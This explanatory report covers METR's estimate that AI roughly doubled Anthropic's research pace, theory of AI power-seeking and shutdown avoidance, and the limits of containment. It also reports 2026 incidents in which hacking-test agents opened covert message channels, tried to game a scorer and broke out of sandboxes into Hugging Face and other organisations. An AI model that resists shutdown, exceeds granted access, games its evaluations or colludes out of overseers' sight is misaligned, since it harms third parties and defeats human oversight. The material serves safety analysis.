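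In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In their basic model, labour replaced computing power fairly easily, which would allow growth to accelerate. But when they assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the day, labour could hardly replace computing power at all.

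Researchers disagree about whether AI systems doing AI research could create feedback strong enough to sustain itself. METR announced a further paper in July 2026, presented by Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham, that models this question. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones, as scaling laws show, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But if new methods work only at full size, the supply of computers will limit the pace however many AI researchers a company can run. In practice, AI companies loosen this limit by continuing to buy more computers.

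### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best direct evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

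The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computation used in training, data on the efficiency of past training methods, records of staff numbers and agent spending, and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

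METR combined this result with everything else its staff had seen and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate, and members of the team disagreed about it. The team had expected such a speed-up to be difficult, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computation.

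The team was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80 percent share means AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

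Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. This fits Christiano's prediction that systems with modest research ability would speed up progress before highly capable ones existed. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

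### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

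Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish a report analyzing its own pace.

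His argument is reasonable for the details of training methods. It is less convincing for the overall size of the acceleration, on which Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report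 understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Other explanations for the doubling

A company that is behind its competitors can catch up quickly by hiring their staff, adopting published methods and seeing which products work. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

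A slow baseline may also exaggerate Anthropic's apparent acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warning that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic improved by 10 index points a year in that period, when 14 would have been normal, and by 19 points in the latest year, it would have accelerated by a factor of 1.9 against its own past but only by about 1.4 against the normal rate. OpenAI's internal index gives little sign that the pace of progress doubled at OpenAI, since the index's recent growth is only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the best models since late 2024.

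Unreleased models explain part of the difference between estimates. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. This makes the acceleration harder for outsiders to detect as it happens. The estimate also depends heavily on the newest and least tested data points.

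The other main candidate is the growth in spending and other inputs that Imas and Garicano pointed to. Their analysis doesn't flatly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in everything else a company can pay for, such as staff, data, experiments and hours of work by its own AI agents.

In the last case the two explanations overlap, because Anthropic gets AI to do the research by paying to run agents. If progress per dollar is rising, the feedback can continue on a constant budget. But if Anthropic is only buying more agent time, the acceleration will fade when it can no longer increase its spending.

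Measures that take spending into account can help separate these cases. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, gave people and AI agents equal amounts of time. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. People made better use of a larger budget. A July 2026 note by Cunningham, listed in METR's index, surveys metrics that compare agents with people as spending changes. A rise in a model's best score is more impressive if the budget needed to reach that score has also fallen.

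### A one-off boost fades

The feedback model also helps interpret METR's result. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort has been doubling every year. AI then doubles monthly research once, while the company's other effort keeps growing as before. Progress at first runs at twice the old pace, but it slows to 1.33 times that pace after one year and 1.14 times after two, because the easier improvements get used up sooner.

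To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI's contribution would have to keep doubling every year. METR's central estimate, an average of 1.9 over a full year, is higher than the average of about 1.6 that a one-off doubling of effort would produce in this example. If that estimate is right, either AI's help was growing during the year or other causes contributed a good deal. METR thinks both happened. It is unclear whether AI's help will grow fast enough in 2027 to sustain the faster pace.

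Direct measurements of how much AI helps AI research vary enormously. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

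People can misjudge even whether AI tools speed up work or slow it down. In METR's study of software developers in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR (2026) believes that developers were probably getting a larger benefit by early 2026, but its follow-up study gave only very weak evidence of how large. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

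Respondents to METR's (2026) survey on AI use estimated that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their median estimate for speed was higher, at 3. These are self-reports too, and METR had reasons to suspect that they were too high. Even if they were accurate, they rise too slowly to keep doubling the pace of research indefinitely in the example above.

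The amount of code is a more objective starting point. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, and their code output would only double. A commenter on Kwa's note made this point. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers have found ways to do less of the other work for each unit of code. It could also mean that much of the code is longer than it needs to be, or that it tests ideas that weren't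 worth testing when code took longer to write.

Each researcher's output will also increase more than the company's progress, since experiments still need computers. A twelvefold personal gain, a twofold gain in research output and a 1.9-fold rise in the index could therefore all describe the same company, though the twelvefold figure is probably much too high.

### Forecasts of automated research

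Forecasters disagree mainly about how soon AI systems will be able to do research without people. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered what it would mean if AI helped as much as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour. The author thought this very unlikely, but if it were true, he would cut his median estimate of the time until a fully automated coder from 4 years to about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's estimate was well above that.

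OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does, and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. That roughly matches Kokotajlo's revised forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027.

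Such extrapolations probably make the last stage of automating AI research look too smooth. The share of work that AI leads can rise quickly while it takes over tasks with clear goals, then more slowly once the remaining tasks are choosing what to study and judging whether a result matters. OpenAI's agents still failed at over half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If a tenth of the work can't be automated and the rest becomes instantaneous, research speeds up at most tenfold, which is still enough to be worrying.

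METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and experienced forecasters about a more modest event. They estimated the probability that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027. At that pace, each year would bring as much progress as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. METR called this unprecedented. Its central estimate for Anthropic a year later is about two-thirds of the way to that threefold pace, and its upper figure reaches it, even though Anthropic's AI systems don't match top researchers in general.

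METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it has little confidence in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Is a smooth acceleration predictable?

A forecaster who expects acceleration can fit a curve that bends upward. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting linear trends, hyperbolic curves (which shoot up towards a particular date) and other shapes, then comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This is a sound way to detect an acceleration that has already happened. Epoch found one but attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that people developed, so we can't infer from its curves how strong the feedback from AI research will be.

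The size of that feedback is very hard to estimate from early data. In the simple model, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, two doublings take 22.7 months with r = 1.2 and 25 months with r = 0.9. No measurement now available could reliably detect that difference. Ten doublings take about 6 years with r = 1.2 and more than 14 with r = 0.9, and progress keeps accelerating only with r = 1.2.

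METR's estimates for Anthropic span a similarly wide range. The table shows how many years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, the company would make in the two years after October 2026.

| Pace after October 2026 | Progress in two years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.3 times the earlier rate | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 1.9 times | 3.8 years |
| Stays at 3 times | 6 years |
| Starts at 2 times and doubles every year | 8.7 years |

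All four paths are smooth. A planner could safely predict that Anthropic's models will improve, and probably that they will improve faster than they did in 2024. But the last path brings more than three times as much progress as the first, so a planner who knows only that progress will be smooth can't tell how capable the models will be in October 2028. Forecasters could predict an acceleration like this only if they also knew how quickly AI's contribution to research was growing, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative remains private.

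## Why would access to tools make a capable system hard to control?

Capability threatens control only if a system uses it against people's wishes (premise 3, on unintended ends and resistance to correction) and has the means to do so (premise 2, on tools). Much of the theory behind premise 3 is older than today's agents and starts from goals that sound harmless.

### How an ordinary goal can lead to self-preservation

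Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its website online, and the agent compares plans by how long the site is likely to stay up. If a technician switches the agent off at 2 a.m., nobody will restart the site when it crashes at 3, so plans in which the agent keeps running score higher. Plans with spare servers, an administrator's password or a larger budget also score higher. Plans in which someone gives the agent a different job score lower. The goal doesn't include survival or money, but the best plans do because both help keep the site online, and they would help with many other jobs too.

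In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These "drives" included improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and protecting their own goals from modification.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims because those aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. He combined it with an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, greater intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent.

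Short summaries of Bostrom's argument tend to leave out its conditions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one without easy ways to gather resources may not find it worthwhile to try. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. If a second agent with the same instructions takes over the website, the first loses nothing by stopping. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

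### What Turner's theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of the claim for Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which actions lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

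Here is a world in the same spirit, but smaller than theirs:

```
start ──> off
  │
  └────> running ──> A
            ├──────> B
            └──────> C
```

The agent stays forever in whichever of the four end states it reaches (off, A, B or C), so its long-run average reward is the reward of that state. If the four rewards are 9, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. "Off" gets the 9 in six of these, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to keep running. Any other four different numbers give the same count. The more end states the agent can reach by running, the smaller the share of assignments in which shutdown is optimal.

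| End states reachable by running | 1 | 3 | 9 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrangements in which running is optimal | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99.9% |

By "most", Turner and colleagues mean counts of this kind. They define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the reward it could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards in the diagram are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" is worth 0.5 on average and "running" is worth 0.75, because the agent can pick the best of three. Running therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also usually optimal. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding immediate death in the video game Pac-Man is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

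The theorem assumes optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In their example, an agent that considered only the next step would not tend to avoid shutdown.

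A more serious limit is that the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A company that wants its agent to stop on command can reward stopping. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

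*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal, as long as changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them to different outcomes. Suppose the agent in the diagram reaches the highest-reward end state only 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Averaged over all 24 arrangements, it still ends up off in a quarter of cases. An agent that picked an end state at random would end up off equally often, which shows that the result comes largely from the number of possible outcomes rather than the agent's cunning.

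*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used in training. This condition is doubtful for language models, because a model trained to produce high-scoring outputs need not pursue the score, or any single goal, when someone uses it. The theorem therefore supports a warning about a kind of agent developers might build, but we need other evidence to tell whether they have built one.

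### Worth having, or worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that power and resources are often useful to have but denies that this makes it rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources or improving its own mind.

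Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by imagining an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires and calculating which choices would be rational for it. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

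The small diagram helps explain how Gallow and Turner can both be right. In it, running carries no penalty and cannot fail, and with random rewards between 0 and 1 it is the better choice 75 percent of the time. If running lowers the agent's reward by 0.25, that share falls to about 50 percent. It also falls to 50 percent if running carries no penalty but chance decides whether the agent lands in A, B or C. In an online exchange about his draft, Gallow described two competing effects of this sort. Plans that seek power are more numerous, which favours them, but they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

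In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) replied to sceptics with a formal analysis. He found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought the claim might have little predictive value, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

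No current agent is in that position. Whether an ordinary agent seeks extra power depends largely on how easy and safe it is to get. For example, few people would rob a bank to finish an errand, but many would use a key left in the door.

### Does a machine need an instinct to survive?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks these worries confuse intelligence with drives that evolution gave animals. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those that failed to protect themselves left fewer descendants. In their view, a machine would have such an instinct only if people built it in.

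Bostrom agrees that a machine need not value survival for its own sake. His argument requires only that being switched off would interfere with its task, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated with a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. In a 2019 online debate, LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.

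Bostrom had already considered a limited goal of this kind. An agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check that there really are 32, but he added the condition that checking uses up nothing the agent values. If another check would raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the gain is 0.0009 of the value of success, so the agent does better to stop if the time or electricity needed is worth more than that to it. LeCun's reply therefore works well for tasks with a clear end. It is weaker for ongoing tasks, such as keeping a website online, which companies also want agents to do. It also relies on developers choosing the right safeguards and on training to instil them.

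*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios assume an agent with a single fixed, overriding aim, and argues that having many values helps an intelligent system stay balanced in an unpredictable world. Current language models are more like a system with many values than like the paperclip maker. But each aim can give the system a reason to keep running, so having many values doesn't remove the problem unless some of them favour accepting correction.

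*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the claim that rational agents will protect their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to do something necessary for a goal it still has. If this is right, rationality alone does not require an agent to resist retraining. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that developers will probably build systems that protect their goals anyway, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for very useful systems that aren't.

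An agent with some reason to avoid shutdown may not resist it, and people may still be able to shut it down if it does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that even if self-preservation is useful to a system, strong extra premises are needed to show that switching it off would be catastrophically difficult, and that nobody has yet stated those premises precisely and supported them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that some criticisms of this kind mean the case must now rest on experiments. Its test gives a model six kinds of task based on the classic drives, and a second model scores each response for signs of convergent reasoning. This measures what a model writes, which may differ from what an agent does with real passwords.

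### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith reached his overall figure of about 5 percent from these probabilities for his six premises. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build capable, planning systems that understand how to use power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
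| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that only look safe enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

He described these figures as subjective probabilities for imprecisely defined claims, and small changes to them have a large effect on their product. Lowering every probability by ten points would bring the product under 2 percent, while raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100 percent, would bring it to about 13 percent. His later estimate of more than 10 percent is therefore a smaller change of mind than it may seem, since raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40 to 57 percent would produce it.

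Critics mostly dispute the middle premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which builds on Gallow's work, argues that showing that agents will seek power in a problematic way requires substantial assumptions about their nature and motivations, including technical assumptions about how they are built. LeCun expects competent designers to include safeguards, which is also a reason to assign the third premise a lower probability. The objection about agents with a single goal is weaker here, because Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise one quantity.

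Only the first four of his premises, at most, need to be true for control to be hard in the sense of the five-step argument. His figures gave those four a combined probability of about 14 percent, nearly three times that of the full argument. Even these premises are stricter than necessary, because they include a trillion dollars of damage, and an agent could be hard to control without causing that much.

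### What tools add

The agent's options matter in all the arguments so far. Tools such as email accounts and payment cards add options and make some of them easy to use. They also create a problem of volume, even if the agent has no unintended goals.

The number of harmful actions is the total number of actions multiplied by the share that do harm. If a company replaces an agent with a safer one but gives it far more work, the number of harmful actions can still rise. The last row of the table assumes that a person can check one action a minute for eight hours a day.

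| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful actions per day | 1 | 10 |
| People needed to check every action | about 2 | about 208 |

The share of actions that are harmful falls tenfold while the number of actions rises a hundredfold, so the company has ten times as many harmful actions. If it keeps its two reviewers, they can check about 1 percent of the new agent's actions, and if they check at random, they will find a harmful one about every ten days. To stay at one harmful action a day, the new agent would have to be a hundred times as reliable as the old one.

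The company may still be better off, because it gets a hundred times as much work for ten times as much harm. If most of the harm consists of duplicate orders or misfiled documents, that is a good trade-off, and people accept similar ones with cars. It becomes worrying when some of the harm is severe. If one harmful action in a thousand is a disaster, the old agent causes a disaster about every three years and the new agent causes one every 100 days.

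Whether an action can be undone matters as much as how often it occurs. An agent that drafts a wrong payment creates work for whoever checks the draft, but one that sends the payment may lose the money for good. Publishing private records or deleting the only copy of a file may also be irreversible. Speed makes this worse, and did so long before language models. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites a faulty trading program at the Knight Capital Group that lost $460 million in 45 minutes, too fast for even a supervisor who could correct every mistake within an hour to prevent the loss.

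Tools also come with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that a service accepts as proof of permission. These often give more access than the task requires. An assistant rescheduling a dentist's appointment only needs to send one email, but access to the whole account also lets it read old messages and receive the password-reset links that other services send. With those links it can get into a bank account, an online shop or an employer's files, though the person who granted the access was probably thinking only of the appointment.

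A developer's list of the tools given to an agent may not cover everything the agent can use, because some tools let it get others. An agent can write new software with a code interpreter, rent more computers with a payment card, open accounts with a browser, and start further agents with enough computing power. A developer who checks each tool separately may also miss what two of them can do together, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five tools to 190 with twenty. For example, an agent can leak confidential files if it has one tool that reads them and another that posts to a public website, though both tools are ordinary.

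These features also reduce the effort and risk that Gallow pointed to. Most goals don't justify a long and risky effort to gain extra access, but if the password is already in a file that the agent has to read, using it may be the quickest way to finish the task. An agent could then exceed its permissions without any general tendency to seek power.

### Could AI systems stay mere tools?

One way to avoid these problems would be to build systems that advise people and never act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He called such a system a "tool", and his example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. A tool works out which action would best achieve an aim, then explains the action, its likely effects and the alternatives to a person. An "agent" also works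 out the best action, but then carries it out. Karnofsky thought people worried about dangerous AI had neglected tools of this kind.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tool AIs. Agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for people. They can also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time can learn better than one that only receives the data it is given.

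Waiting for human approval can delay an agent more than people expect. An agent that takes two seconds per step finishes a 200-step job in about seven minutes. If a person needs five minutes to approve each step, the job takes nearly 17 hours. Users under time pressure will tend to approve steps without reading them, or turn the approvals off.

Karnofsky was right that a capable system doesn't have to be an agent, since a language model becomes one only when someone adds a harness. Whoever builds the harness therefore chooses between tool and agent for each product. As Gwern argued, the incentives favor agents, and companies now sell them widely. Even a tool that only advises can be unsafe, because people can follow bad advice, especially if they have stopped checking it.

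### Is control impossible in principle?

Some researchers make a much stronger claim, that mathematics rules out control of a sufficiently capable system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve this problem for every program and input.

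The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, which is harmless in itself, and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
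4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the perfect harm checker can't exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive version of the argument. A program could contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any prediction the checker made about that program would be wrong.

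The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that works for all possible programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed this out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, an engineer can be certain that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops will do nothing else. Developers need to control the particular systems they build, and they can design those systems to be easier to analyse.

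Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input, so a guarantee about the machine would require a guarantee about all programs. CSER replied that developers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This is a fair answer in principle, but an agent with a code interpreter and internet access comes close to meeting the assumption because it can download and run almost any program. People give agents these tools because they are useful.

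Even then, the theorem rules out only a perfect checker. A checker may answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its users can block everything in the last group. This will stop some harmless programs, but the halting problem doesn't prevent the checker from being right whenever it answers "safe". Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. Few people demand a zero error rate from any other technology. In the article's 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted that people use smartphones daily without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but doubted that such confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

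The mathematics is also disputed. Alfonseca and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, and that deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) nevertheless uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify alignment.

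Melo and colleagues accept that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned, but show that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned ones from proven parts. For any model that always finishes its calculation, they propose a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. The filter guarantees only what the test checks, and nobody knows how to write a test that fully captures what people want.

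A language model that produces a limited amount of text always stops, but an agent that runs the model in a loop may continue indefinitely, and testing single outputs does not cover the effect of the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps, or a design that always reaches a final state. It then becomes possible in principle to determine whether the agent behaves as required, but doing so may still be impractical. Checking every possible input of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, would take about 10^90 tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

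## What have AI agents with tools done without permission?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published detailed evidence of agents attacking real people or organisations without anyone asking them to. These attacks happened during tests of hacking ability.

In such a test, an agent usually has to break into another computer and retrieve a secret piece of text called the "flag". The testers switch off the model's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers, to find out the most it could do to help a criminal. The agent normally works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems.

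### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to use it to get the flag. The agents could run code and install software from an internal package server, but they weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

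METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through the package server and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

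Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had got them. (METR infers what the agents expected from their chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts.) They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got the flags, so they could have passed without the attack, just by submitting the flags.

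The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by combining flaws in its software with user credentials left exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and took credentials for other internal services. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

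Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert triggered by agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

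Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the package server and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours.

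Erasing the messages had not removed the agents' tendency to write them. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training and that the training had reinforced this behavior.

METR's investigation had serious limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made a number of errors. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

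### Three organisations breached by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents. The earliest incidents date from April.

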